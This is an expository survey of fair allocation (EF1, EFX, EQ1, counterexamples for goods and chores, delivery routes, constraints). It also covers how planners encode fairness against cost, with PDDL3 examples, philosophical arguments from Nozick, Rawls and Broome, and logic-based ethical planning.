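An EF1 allocation of goods always exists, provided that an extra good never makes a bundle worse. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, in *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026), trace this result to the *envy-cycle procedure* of Lipton and colleagues, which hands out goods one at a time:

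1. Give the next good to an agent whom nobody envies.
2. If there is no such agent, some agents must envy one another in a circle. Give each agent in the circle the bundle that it envies, and repeat until there is an agent whom nobody envies.

Suppose Ann and Ben have these values for four goods:

| | Lamp | Rug | Desk | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

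Ann gets the lamp first. Ben now envies Ann and nobody envies Ben, so Ben gets the rug. Ann values the lamp at 1 and the rug at 4, while Ben values the rug at 2 and the lamp at 5. Each envies the other, so they swap. Neither now envies the other, so the desk can go to either of them, say Ann. Ben then values his own bundle at 5 and Ann's at 6, so the sofa must go to Ben. In the final allocation, Ann values her own bundle at 7 and Ben's at 9. The allocation is EF1 because removing the sofa from Ben's bundle reduces its value to Ann to 1. It is not EFX because removing the lamp instead leaves a value of 8, which is still more than 7.

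The procedure works because nobody envies the recipient just before a good is handed over, so removing that good would eliminate any envy the handover creates. A swap leaves the bundles intact and gives everyone in the circle one they prefer. Neither step requires additive valuations, which matters for the routes discussed later.

For chores, the next item goes to an agent who envies nobody, since that agent can drop the new chore and still envy nobody. Swapping bundles can break EF1, even when the swap lowers an agent's cost. Suppose Ann swaps her only chore, which costs her 10, for four chores that cost her 2 each, and Cal's bundle would cost her 3. Her old bundle satisfied EF1 because dropping its one chore left 0. Her new bundle costs her 8 but violates EF1, because dropping one chore leaves 6. Zhang credits Bhaskar, Sricharan and Vaish with a version of the procedure that avoids this.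 An envious agent may swap only for the bundle that would cost it least, so nobody in the circle envies anyone afterwards.

### Adding Pareto efficiency

The procedure can be wasteful. Ann and Ben ended with 7 and 8, but they would have 12 and 9 if Ann had the rug and the sofa and Ben had the lamp and the desk. That allocation also has the highest Nash welfare, 12 × 9 = 108. *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) cites a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that, with additive goods, any allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient.

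The proof of EF1 is short. Write a and b for Ann's and Ben's valuations and X and Y for their bundles, and suppose that Ann envies Ben. Among the goods in Y that Ann values, let g be the one with the smallest ratio b(g)/a(g), so that moving it costs Ben least for each unit that Ann gains. Since the product is already at its maximum, moving g to Ann cannot raise it. With additive values, this simplifies to

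a(g) · b(Y) / b(g) ≤ a(X) + a(g).

Because g has the smallest ratio, the left side is at least a(Y). Hence a(Y) − a(g) ≤ a(X), so Ann's envy disappears once g is removed from Y.

According to He and Tao, Mahara proved in 2026 that EF1 and Pareto efficiency are also compatible for additive chores. The two properties can be incompatible when goods have diminishing returns, or *submodular* valuations, meaning that a good adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, gives an example with two agents and eight goods in which every extra good adds value but no EF1 allocation is Pareto efficient. For two agents and seven or fewer goods that always add value, an allocation with both properties always exists.

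EFX conflicts with efficiency even when values are additive. An allocation is *α-EFX* if each agent values its own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. For every α above 2/3, *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) constructs a case with four agents and nine goods in which no α-EFX allocation is Pareto efficient.

### Eight goods with no EFX allocation

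Researchers proposed EFX in 2016, and for about ten years nobody knew whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists. Plaut and Roughgarden proved that one does for two agents, and Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved it for three agents with additive valuations. In 2026, Akrami and colleagues showed that an EFX allocation may not exist for three agents and eight goods when valuations are not additive. Their counterexample extends to any n ≥ 3 agents with n + 5 or more goods. They also proved that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents and at most seven goods, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse.

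The eight goods are two each of types A, B and C, plus single goods x and y. The three agents, a, b and c, each have one type as their own. These are their favourite combinations:

| Agent | Worth 7 | Worth 6 | Worth 5 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | BCx | Ay | BC | Ax |
| b | ACx | By | AC | Bx |
| c | ABx | Cy | AB | Cx |

Every other pair is worth at most 3, a single good is worth 1, and a larger bundle is worth as much as the best combination in it.

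If the triples have no special value, only one EFX allocation exists, apart from versions that rename the agents and their types together. Agent a gets Ay, agent b gets BCCx and agent c gets AB. Agent a values its own bundle at 6 and each of the others at no more than 5, the value of the pair BC. If the triples are worth 7, this allocation fails, because removing one C from agent b's bundle leaves BCx, which agent a prefers to Ay.

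Raising the value of the triples does not create a new EFX allocation. Every special triple contains x, so only one agent can hold one. Suppose agent a holds BCx. Removing a good can leave Bx, worth 4 to agent b, or Cx, worth 4 to agent c, so both need bundles worth at least 4. The remaining goods can satisfy both only if agent b takes AC and agent c takes AB. That leaves y, and whichever bundle receives it will contain By or Cy along with at least one other good. Either agent b or agent c then has a bundle worth 5 but values that pair at 6, and the pair remains after another good is removed.

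These values do not have diminishing returns, since A and y are worth 1 each but 6 together. But whether an allocation is EFX depends only on how each agent ranks the bundles. Akrami and colleagues therefore replaced the values with others that preserve every strict preference and do have diminishing returns. In the new version, each good covers certain features, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features its goods cover, with each feature counted once.

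The first version of the counterexample came from a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For a given number of agents and goods, the researchers wrote a formula that has a solution exactly when some set of preferences leaves no EFX allocation. Zhang explains that the formula represents preferences as comparisons between bundles. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because three agents can divide eight goods in only 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, but searching through the possible rankings of 256 bundles is hard. The solver proved that the formula for seven goods has no solution, and a case analysis drawn from that proof led to the counterexample with eight. The researchers then used another solver to find a more symmetric example, which gave them a proof short enough to check by hand.

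### Chores, and the open case of additive goods

For chores, EFX can fail even when costs are additive. He and Tao prove this for every number of agents from four up. Their example for four agents has 13 chores in three groups:

| | 3 chores in group A | 5 chores in group B | 5 chores in group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each |

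All the chores together cost each agent 100. He and Tao first show that no agent can take two of the large chores in group A, so three agents take one each and one agent takes none. Suppose agent 1 takes none, and its bundle contains x chores from B and y from C. This bundle must cost every other agent at least 20. Otherwise, one of them could hold nothing besides its large chore, the other two could hold at most one small chore each, and agent 1 would have too much work. The bundle's cost is x + 7y for agent 2 and 7x + y for agents 3 and 4. Since x and y are at most 5, both sums reach 20 only if x and y are at least 3.

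Agent 1's cost is then at least 3 + 21 = 24, or 23 after dropping its cheapest chore. At most two chores remain in group C, so one of the other three agents has none of them. That agent has at most one large chore and two from group B, which would cost agent 1 at most 22. Agent 1 therefore envies that agent even after dropping a chore, so no EFX allocation exists.

He and Tao explain why this idea works for goods but may fail for chores. With goods, the agent without a large item needs a bundle that it values enough but that the others don't value too much, and removing goods one at a time always produces one. With chores, the bundle must be burdensome enough to everyone else but barely burdensome to its holder, and such a bundle may not exist.

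The additive case is still open for three agents with chores and for four or more agents with goods. Zhang used solvers to prove that three agents with up to eight additive chores always have an EFX allocation. For goods, *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, November 30, 2026) lists existence proofs for four agents with at most nine goods, and for any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them. Epoch AI includes the question in a collection of unsolved problems and asks for a table of whole-number values with no EFX allocation. It regards the result for chores as some evidence that such a table exists.

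### When a bundle costs as much as its route

Results for additive costs have limited use in planning because the cost of a job usually depends on the route, as in the warehouse. *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, 2023) models couriers who deliver orders along roads that branch out from a depot without forming loops. Order f is 4 units from the depot, and order g is one unit farther along the same road. Delivering them separately costs 4 + 5 = 9, but delivering both on one trip costs 5. Costs in this model are submodular, meaning that an extra stop adds no more to a long round than to a shorter one contained in it.

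Suppose two couriers must deliver seven orders, a to g. If one takes a, b and f and the other takes c, d, e and g, their routes cost 5 and 6, and the division is EF1. If they exchange f for c, the costs fall to 3 and 5, so the original division is not Pareto efficient. But the new one is not EF1, because the second courier's route still costs at least 4 after dropping any one order. Hosseini and colleagues show that no division of these orders is both EF1 and Pareto efficient, even though the couriers are identical. If costs were additive, identical couriers would always have a division that is both.

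| Guarantee | Additive values or costs | Submodular values or costs |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | Always exists | Always exists |
| EF1 with Pareto efficiency | Always exists | Can fail with two agents |
| EFX for goods | Exists for up to three agents; open from four | Can fail from three agents and eight goods |
| EFX for chores | Can fail from four agents; open for three | Can fail with three agents and six chores |
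| EFX with identical agents | Always exists | Always exists |

*A Note on EFX Inapproximability for Chores* (Christoforidis, 2026) gives the example with three agents and six chores. Its cost functions were designed to rule out EFX, not taken from a map, so the table shows which guarantees are missing, not how often real delivery rounds lack an EFX division. An EFX division always exists when all couriers have the same costs. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025) studies roads of different lengths, where costs are still submodular and identical for all couriers.

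In real planning problems, the cost of the shortest round trip need not be submodular if the roads form loops. In the warehouse, a robot's cost for a hammer job also depends on whether other robots have taken both hammers, so the robot's own bundle does not determine it. Testing for envy also takes extra planning, because it requires working out what each robot's cost would have been for every other robot's jobs.

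### Limited capacity and conflicting items

The definitions so far assume that any agent could take any bundle, but a courier with a small van cannot carry a large van's load, and a nurse cannot work two overlapping shifts. Suppose two couriers earn 1 per unit of parcel size, and their vans hold 10 and 4 units. If both vans are full, the courier with the small van earns 4 and envies the other's 10. Ordinary envy-freeness would require the large van to carry at most 4 units, leaving it mostly empty.

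Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam (2026), in *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints*, use *feasible envy-freeness* instead. An agent compares its bundle only with the parts of another bundle that it could take. The most valuable part of the large load that fits in the small van is worth 4, so the small van's courier has no feasible envy. The same test applies to the unassigned items, known as *charity*. For divisible goods with additive values and capacity limits like those of the vans, Barman and colleagues prove that there is always an allocation that is both feasibly envy-free and Pareto efficient.

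For indivisible goods, an earlier algorithm always achieves the EFX version of the condition. All the goods start in charity, the pool of unassigned goods. As long as some agent prefers a set of goods in charity that is feasible for it to its own bundle, the algorithm finds a smallest such set, meaning one with no smaller part that any agent would prefer to its own bundle. It gives the set to the agent who prefers it and returns that agent's old bundle to charity. Each exchange makes one agent better off and nobody worse off, so the process ends. Because each set was the smallest possible, removing any good from it eliminates all feasible envy.

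Feasible envy-freeness takes the capacities as given. If the company decided who drives the large van, the courier with the small one may still have a complaint about that decision, which the test will not detect.

*Fair Allocation under Conflict Constraints* (Equbal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies allocation when some pairs of items cannot go to the same agent. It calls an allocation *maximal* if no unassigned item can be given to any agent without creating a conflict. A maximal EF1 allocation of goods always exists for two agents, whatever the conflicts, but may not exist for three or more, even if they all have the same valuation.

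Pareto efficiency is harder to reconcile with EF1 than maximality is. In one of their examples, six goods form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours, like six shifts around the clock that pay 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. In every Pareto-efficient allocation between two workers, one gets the three better-paid shifts and earns 6, while the other gets the rest and earns 3. Removing one shift from the better bundle leaves 4, which is still more than 3, so EF1 fails. The workers could instead earn 3 each by taking one shift of each kind from opposite sides of the ring, but two shifts would then go unfilled because each worker already has a shift that conflicts with each of them.

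### Envy-freeness and near-equal values

Ruling out envy may conflict with ruling out large gaps in utility between agents. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses *equitability up to one good* (EQ1) as the second requirement. An allocation is EQ1 if, for any two agents, the first values its own bundle at least as much as the second values its own after some one good is removed from the second agent's bundle. Unlike envy-freeness, EQ1 compares one agent's utility with another's, so the paper scales the valuations to give all the goods together the same total value for every agent.

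Their three-agent construction works with these numbers, for example:

| | Good 1 | Goods 2 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 31 | 1 each | 36 |
| Cal | 6 | 6 each | 36 |

At least one of Ann and Ben does not get good 1, and that agent values their own bundle at 5 or less. If Cal had two goods, Cal's bundle would still be worth 6 to Cal after one was removed, so EQ1 limits Cal to one good. Ann and Ben must then share at least five goods, so one of them gets at least three. Cal values that agent's bundle at 18 or more, and still at 12 or more after one good is removed, but values their own at 6 or less, which violates EF1.

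If all agents have the same valuation, EF1 and EQ1 are the same condition. The example above has only one agent whose valuation differs from the rest. With two agents and equal totals, an allocation that satisfies both always exists. If every good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent and the totals are equal, Hosseini and colleagues prove that such an allocation always exists for up to seven agents, and they construct a case with 113 agents and 341 goods where none does. The cases from 8 to 112 agents are open. For chores with a disutility of either 0 or 1, some allocation always satisfies even the stronger versions of both conditions, which must hold whichever item is removed.

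### Ways out

When no allocation meets a condition, a planner can leave some items unassigned. According to Akrami and colleagues, n agents can always have an EFX allocation of goods if up to n − 2 goods may stay unassigned. For three agents, that is at most one good, even in the example with eight goods. One is also enough for four agents with additive values. This approach suits an estate, where the heirs can sell the last item and split the money, better than a warehouse where every job has to be done. Allowing chores to go unassigned makes the condition trivial, since a plan that assigns no chores causes no envy.

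Another option is to accept an approximation. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) shows that any number of agents with additive values can have an allocation in which each agent values its own bundle at least 64.77% as much as any other agent's bundle after any one good is removed. For up to eight agents, the guarantee rises to two thirds. When additional goods have diminishing returns, Akrami and colleagues report that one half is always possible and show that no general guarantee can exceed about 96%. If the only assumption is that extra goods never make a bundle worse, no positive percentage can be guaranteed.

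For additive chores, Christoforidis cites a guarantee that after an agent drops any one chore, their remaining cost is at most twice what it would be with another agent's bundle. Christoforidis also constructs a case with 255 agents and 764 chores in which no factor below 2 is possible, but each agent's cost there is the larger of two sums, so it is not additive. A factor of 2 is a weak guarantee for employees, since it allows one person's remaining workload to be double a colleague's.

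The modeller can also choose a weaker condition. *EF2X Exists for Four Agents* proves that four agents with additive values always have an allocation of goods in which removing any two goods from an envied bundle eliminates the envy. EF1 is weaker in one important way, because the modeller may choose which item to remove, including the car. But EF1 is the only condition in the table above that different robots with submodular route costs can always meet. A modeller who finds it too weak can treat a stricter condition as a goal to weigh against cost or, if the jobs recur, balance the shares over several days.

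## Fairness as a hard constraint, a priority or a weighted goal

After choosing a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in workloads, a modeller must decide how it should count against cost. As before, c(π) is the cost of plan π, and u(π) is its unfairness. The two can be combined in three common ways:

- A *threshold* makes fairness a hard constraint. The planner minimizes c(π) among the plans with u(π) ≤ τ, where τ is a limit that the modeller sets.
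- A *lexicographic priority* ranks the two aims. With fairness first, the planner finds the lowest achievable u(π) and uses cost only to choose among the plans that achieve it. With cost first, it uses fairness only to choose among the cheapest plans.
- A *weighted sum* adds them together. The planner minimizes c(π) + λu(π), where λ is the extra cost that the modeller would accept to reduce unfairness by one unit.

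### How the encoding changes the plan

Suppose a planner for the warehouse has the options below. In the cheap plan, the blue robot does all eight jobs. The figures for the other two plans are invented.

| | Cost | Gap | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan | 9 | 8 | 9 + 8λ |
| Middle plan | 13 | 5 | 13 + 5λ |
| Even plan | 16 | 1 | 16 + λ |

A threshold of 5 excludes the cheap plan, and the middle plan costs less than the even one, so the planner returns the middle plan. No weight λ selects the middle plan. It beats the cheap plan only if 13 + 5λ < 9 + 8λ, which requires λ > 4/3, and it beats the even plan only if 13 + 5λ < 16 + λ, which requires λ < 3/4. Weights below 1 select the cheap plan, and weights above 1 select the even plan. A lexicographic priority does not select the middle plan either, because putting cost first gives the cheap plan and putting fairness first gives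 the even one.

On a graph of cost against gap, a straight line from the cheap plan to the even plan passes through a cost of 12 at a gap of 5. The middle plan costs 13, which puts it above the line, so no weighted sum selects it. If it cost 11, any weight between 2/3 and 5/4 would select it.

A threshold, by contrast, can reproduce any choice that a positive weight makes. Suppose the plan with the lowest weighted sum has a gap of 5. Any plan with a lower cost and a gap of 5 or less would have a lower sum, so no such plan exists, and a threshold of 5 leads to the same choice. Giving fairness priority is equivalent to setting the threshold at the lowest gap that any plan achieves, but the planner has to find that gap first.

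### When a weight gives the same result

Weights and thresholds are equivalent in *convex* problems. In these, any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and its cost and unfairness are no higher than the same blend of the two solutions' values. Dividing hours of work can be convex, but dividing eight whole jobs is not.

Suppose the work is divisible and the lowest cost of achieving a gap of g is 9 + (8 − g)²/7, for any g from 1 to 8. A gap of 8 still costs 9 and a gap of 1 still costs 16. With a threshold of 5, the cost is 9 + 9/7, or about 10.3. To find the matching weight λ, we add λg to the cost and set the derivative to zero, which gives λ = 2(8 − g)/7. At g = 5, that is 6/7. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, and it equals the rate at which cost rises as the threshold tightens. In general, the equivalence also needs some solution to be strictly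 fairer than the threshold requires. Even then, a modeller who wants a gap of 5 usually has to solve the constrained problem, or try one weight after another, to find the weight of 6/7.

A very large weight can have the same effect as giving fairness priority, whether or not the problem is convex. If gaps are whole numbers, any weight greater than the difference between the highest and lowest plan costs is enough. That difference is 7 in the warehouse example, so a weight of 8 is enough. Similarly, when costs are whole numbers, a weight below 1/7 gives cost priority, because the gaps also differ by at most 7. But a weight that is large enough for one day's jobs may be too small for the next day's, when a fairer plan could require a much longer route.

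### Hard and soft requirements in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, explain how PDDL's constraints and preferences work. Constraints apply to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through, using operators such as `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once` and `at end`. If each job action adds one to a counter called `jobs`, a modeller can require the robots' totals to differ by at most one:

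```
(:constraints
  (forall (?r1 ?r2 - robot)
    (at end (<= (- (jobs ?r1) (jobs ?r2)) 1))))
```

Replacing `at end` with `always` would make the requirement much stricter. The blue robot could not do a second job until the other two had each done one, even if the second job were on the next square.

Labelling the condition as a *preference* makes it soft, and the penalty for breaking it goes into the metric, the quantity that the planner minimizes:

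```
(:constraints
  (forall (?r1 ?r2 - robot)
    (preference balance
      (at end (<= (- (jobs ?r1) (jobs ?r2)) 1)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (energy-used) (* 4 (is-violated balance))))
```

Here `preference` comes after `forall`, so each pair of robots has its own preference, and `is-violated` counts how many are broken. If `preference` came before `forall`, the whole team would have a single preference, and one uneven pair would incur the same penalty as several.

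PDDL3 does not record how badly a plan breaks a preference. The divisions (8, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 2) both break the condition for two pairs of robots, so both get a penalty of 8. A modeller can distinguish them with a series of preferences that limit each pair's gap to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7. Then (8, 0, 0) breaks 14 preferences and (4, 2, 2) breaks two. Gerevini and Long use a similar method in a problem from the 2006 planning competition, where the penalty is 12 for storing goods at level one, 10 at level two, 8 at level three and nothing at level four.

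Some of their examples already concern the division of work. One is a preference for using every aircraft, perhaps to spread the workload, even if another plan would burn 100 units less fuel. In the competition problem, the penalty is 3 for leaving a truck unused and 13 for breaking a rule about the order in which goods reach the depot.

They also warn that giving a preference absolute priority over a resource cost is "particularly tricky", because its weight must exceed any possible cost and the modeller may be unable to work out what that is. Their solution is to compress the cost. If C is the preference, the planner minimizes

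is-violated(C) + 1 − 1/(total time).

For plans that take at least one unit of time, the part of the formula that depends on time is always below 1, so no saving in time can make up for breaking C. Among plans that satisfy C, the fastest still scores best. The formula fails for shorter plans. A plan that breaks C but takes 0.1 units scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. Lower scores are better, so it beats any plan that satisfies C and takes longer than 1 unit. Replacing the total time with one plus the total time fixes this.

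### The argument for a hard constraint

Some philosophers hold that a fair share is not the kind of thing that anyone may trade for efficiency. If they are right, there is a case against using weights at all:

1. A person's claim to a fair share may not give way to a larger total benefit.
2. In a weighted sum, the claim gives way whenever the saving is large enough. At a weight of 10, for example, the planner accepts seven more units of gap if they save more than 70 units of cost.
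3. Fairness must therefore be a hard constraint.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against trades of this kind. People often make a sacrifice now for a greater benefit later, and a utilitarian may think a society can do the same across its members. Nozick replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, that no single being both makes the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit. There are only separate people, and the one who makes the sacrifice gets nothing back. Nozick concluded that rights are *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever goal it would serve.

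On this view, violating a right is not justified even if it reduces the number of rights violations. A must not kill B, even if that is the only way to stop W from killing three people. A planner that minimizes the number of overworked employees therefore does not observe a side constraint, because it would overwork one person to spare two others.

A utilitarian can answer that reducing total cost is rational in itself, and that a person's choices about their own life are the special case where only one person is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this answer and finds Nozick's argument from separate lives to strict rights suggestive but not compelling.

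Nozick's theory is also hard to use in support of making planners equalize workloads, because he objected to imposing sacrifices on people for any social goal, including a better distribution. His side constraints forbid acts such as killing, assault and enslavement. A modeller can borrow the form of his theory but needs another reason to apply it to shares of work, such as a contract that limits an employee's hours.

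Rawls's theory is closer to what the argument needs, because it gives principles of distribution priority over efficiency. Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes Rawls's account of a lexical order, in which a principle has no influence until the ones above it "are either fully met or do not apply". According to Pomona College's *Rawls’s Principles of Justice*, Rawls put basic liberties first and allowed a society to restrict them only for the sake of liberty. He also ranked the principle that governs social and economic inequalities above efficiency and the sum of advantages.

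Wintein and Heilmann's requirement to satisfy claims before dividing in proportion works as a priority within fairness. Suppose two people each have a claim to 10 units, the first claim is three times as strong as the second, and there are 16 units to give out. Dividing all 16 in the ratio 3:1 would give the first person 12, which is more than they can claim. Limiting the first person to 10 and keeping the ratio would give the second person 3⅓ and leave 2⅔ unused. Because satisfying claims takes priority over keeping the ratio, the first person gets 10 and the second gets the remaining 6.

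Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because ruling out weights leaves lexicographic priority as well as constraints. A threshold constraint also permits trades. With a limit of 5, the planner picks the middle plan over the even one, accepting four more units of gap to save three units of cost. If fairness may never give way to efficiency, it must have lexicographic priority. A threshold makes sense if people have a claim to a definite minimum, such as a day off each week, and anything beyond that is negotiable.

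The second premise also depends on how large savings can get. In any problem with a finite number of plans, a large enough weight on fairness prevents the planner from choosing a less fair plan to reduce cost. An opponent of such trades can still object to weighing fairness against cost, but in that problem, ruling out the trades would not change the choice of plan.

### Objections to constraints and priorities

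Broome thinks that fairness matters but does not always take priority. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing one, because the greater good overrides fairness. A planner with fairness as a hard constraint would toss the coin. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) finds a similar conflict in the rationing of medical care.

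One reply is to add an exception. Nozick left open whether rights must yield to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and a modeller could require a gap of at most 5 unless meeting it adds more than some amount K to the cost. In the warehouse, the middle plan adds 4 to the cost of the cheap plan, so the requirement applies if K is 4 but not if K is 3. This concedes part of Broome's point, since fairness now gives way when it would add more than K to the cost. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick's discussion for shifting between "to some extent" and "entirely", and it is easy to make the same shift when discussing fairness.

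Another reply is that the stakes in Broome's example are unusual. Saving four more lives may justify an unfair procedure, but it does not follow that saving four units of energy does. A company may reasonably treat a limit on working hours as absolute in its scheduling program, where only fuel and time are at stake, and still accept that an emergency would justify breaking it.

A threshold can be as arbitrary as a weight. Nothing in the warehouse makes a gap of 5 acceptable and a gap of 6 unacceptable, and nothing there justifies a weight of 1 either. But a threshold is easier to discuss because people can say what a gap of 5 means for their working day. Some thresholds also come from a law or a contract. Otherwise, the planner can compute the cheapest plan for every possible threshold and show people the results. In the warehouse example, people could then choose among three plans instead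 of debating a number.

A small gain in fairness can also raise the cost a lot. Tightening the warehouse threshold from 5 to 4 raises the cost from 13 to 16, and putting fairness first can raise it much more. A planner that puts fairness first and measures energy to two decimal places will choose a plan with a gap of 0.99 and a cost of 60 over one with a gap of 1.00 and a cost of 16. Exact ties are rare with such a fine measure, so cost almost never affects the choice. According to Cliffipedia's *Lexical order (ethics)*, Rawls admitted that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct", though he thought some ordering necessary.

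Rounding the gaps before comparing them prevents the most extreme results but introduces new cut-off points. It works better than treating any two gaps less than 1 apart as equal. Under that rule, a gap of 1.0 would tie with 1.6, and 1.6 with 2.2, but 1.0 would rank ahead of 2.2, so the planner would have no consistent ranking.

Finally, a constraint may exclude every plan, as a limit of 0 on the gap does when three robots have eight jobs. The planner can find the smallest achievable gap and allow a fixed margin above it, which leaves at least one plan if the jobs can be done. It can turn the constraint into a preference with a heavy penalty, then return a plan and report what it violates. Or it can return no plan, and the company can hire another worker, buy a third hammer or postpone some of the jobs. When several requirements conflict, someone must also decide which to give up.

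### Giving up as few values as possible

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal way to make that decision. It lists fairness, justice and respect for human integrity among the abstract values that a planner might promote. It represents each value as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for describing how facts change over time. The main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For instance, G ¬dangerous is true of a plan if no state in the plan is dangerous. A rule that every robot must do some work could consist of one formula for each robot, such as F orange-worked.

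A *moral problem* consists of a set of values Ω, a description of what the actions do, and an initial state. The problem is a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies every value in Ω. The term covers conflicts between any values, including trivial ones. For example, if the warehouse has only two hammers and three values each require a different robot to do a hammer job, a plan can satisfy any two of the values but not all three.

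This conflict depends on the initial state, since a third hammer would remove it. Grandi and colleagues call a conflict *physical* if it arises from every initial state because of what the actions can do. They call a conflict *logical* if it would arise whatever the actions did, like the one between "the orange robot never works" and "every robot works at some point".

To escape a conflict, the planner has to drop some values until the rest are compatible. The result is a *contraction*. Every plan generates one, namely the set of values that it satisfies, so the useful question is which contractions sacrifice least. Grandi and colleagues define two standards:

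- A contraction is *qualitatively minimal* if nobody can add another value from Ω to it without restoring the conflict.
- It is *quantitatively minimal* if no other contraction keeps more values.

If one plan satisfies just value 1 and the only alternative satisfies just values 2 and 3, both {1} and {2, 3} pass the qualitative test, but only {2, 3} passes the quantitative one. Neither test takes into account how important the values are. In one example, a robot can obey either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open" but not both, and the two choices count as equally good.

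They therefore rank the values in levels, Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on. To compare two plans, the planner finds the highest level at which the plans satisfy different values. One plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does at that level, and at least one more. A quantitative version instead compares the number of values satisfied at each level.

The choice between the qualitative and counting versions matters for fairness. In the hammer example, nobody has a reason to rank one robot's value above another's, so all three values belong on the same level. A plan that leaves out the blue robot and a plan that leaves out the orange one then satisfy different pairs of values. Under the qualitative version, the plans are incomparable because neither pair contains the other, even if one plan has a much lower cost. Under the counting version, each plan satisfies two values, so they tie and the next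 level, which might be cost, can decide between them.

Grandi and colleagues call the agent's own goals desires and add them as an extra level to the ranking of values. The agent's *degree of morality*, μ, is the position of that level. With two levels of values, the desires come first when μ = 1, between the two levels when μ = 2, and last when μ = 3.

In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It has two desires, to reach its destination and to reach it without delay.

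| Plan | No danger | No annoyance | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn, then move, away from the theatre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Horn, then move, near the theatre | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For a routine delivery, μ is 3. Away from the theatre, both plans are safe but the horn causes annoyance, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can set μ to 2. Arriving without delay now outranks avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds the horn away from the theatre. Near the theatre it still asks, because safety outranks both. If μ were 1, the robot would sound the horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting μ to 2 or 3 for this robot.

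A hospital could put a value about the porters' workloads on the second level in the same way, so that only urgent deliveries override it. But the hospital could not easily express how uneven the workloads are. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan satisfies by degree, and fairness is usually measured by degree. The robot in the example has the same problem with delays. At μ = 2, it uses the horn to avoid any delay, whether ten seconds or ten minutes.

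It is *PSPACE-complete* to decide whether a moral problem is a conflict, whether a contraction is qualitatively minimal, or whether any plan up to a given length beats the current one. These are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete, so adding values does not move the problem into a harder class. Comparing two given plans is much easier. A program can do it in polynomial time by simulating both plans, checking each formula against the resulting states and finding the level that separates the plans.

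The framework covers a single agent whose actions have deterministic effects in a known environment. This would include a central planner that moves the warehouse robots one at a time, but not robots with conflicting values of their own. Grandi and colleagues left that extension and tests on actual robots for later work.

### Moral tests for a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) assess whether a finished plan is permissible under a given moral principle. They judge the plan as a whole because an action that looks bad by itself may be necessary for a better result later. Fairness also depends on the whole plan, since a robot may do several jobs in a row on a day that ends with equal workloads.

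The modeller gives every action and fact a positive, negative or zero moral value. The program then applies one of these principles:

- *Deontological*: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- *Utilitarian*: no reachable final state has a higher total value.
- *Do no harm*: any harm in the final state would still be there if the agent skipped any part of the plan.
- *Asimovian*, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics: no alternative plan could avoid any harm in the final state.
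- *Do no instrumental harm*: no harm is a means to the agent's goal.
- *Double effect*: no action is bad in itself, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has positive total value.

Lindner and colleagues test the principles on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can pull a lever to divert the trolley towards one other person in the first version, or push a man off a bridge into its path in the second.

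| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
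| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |

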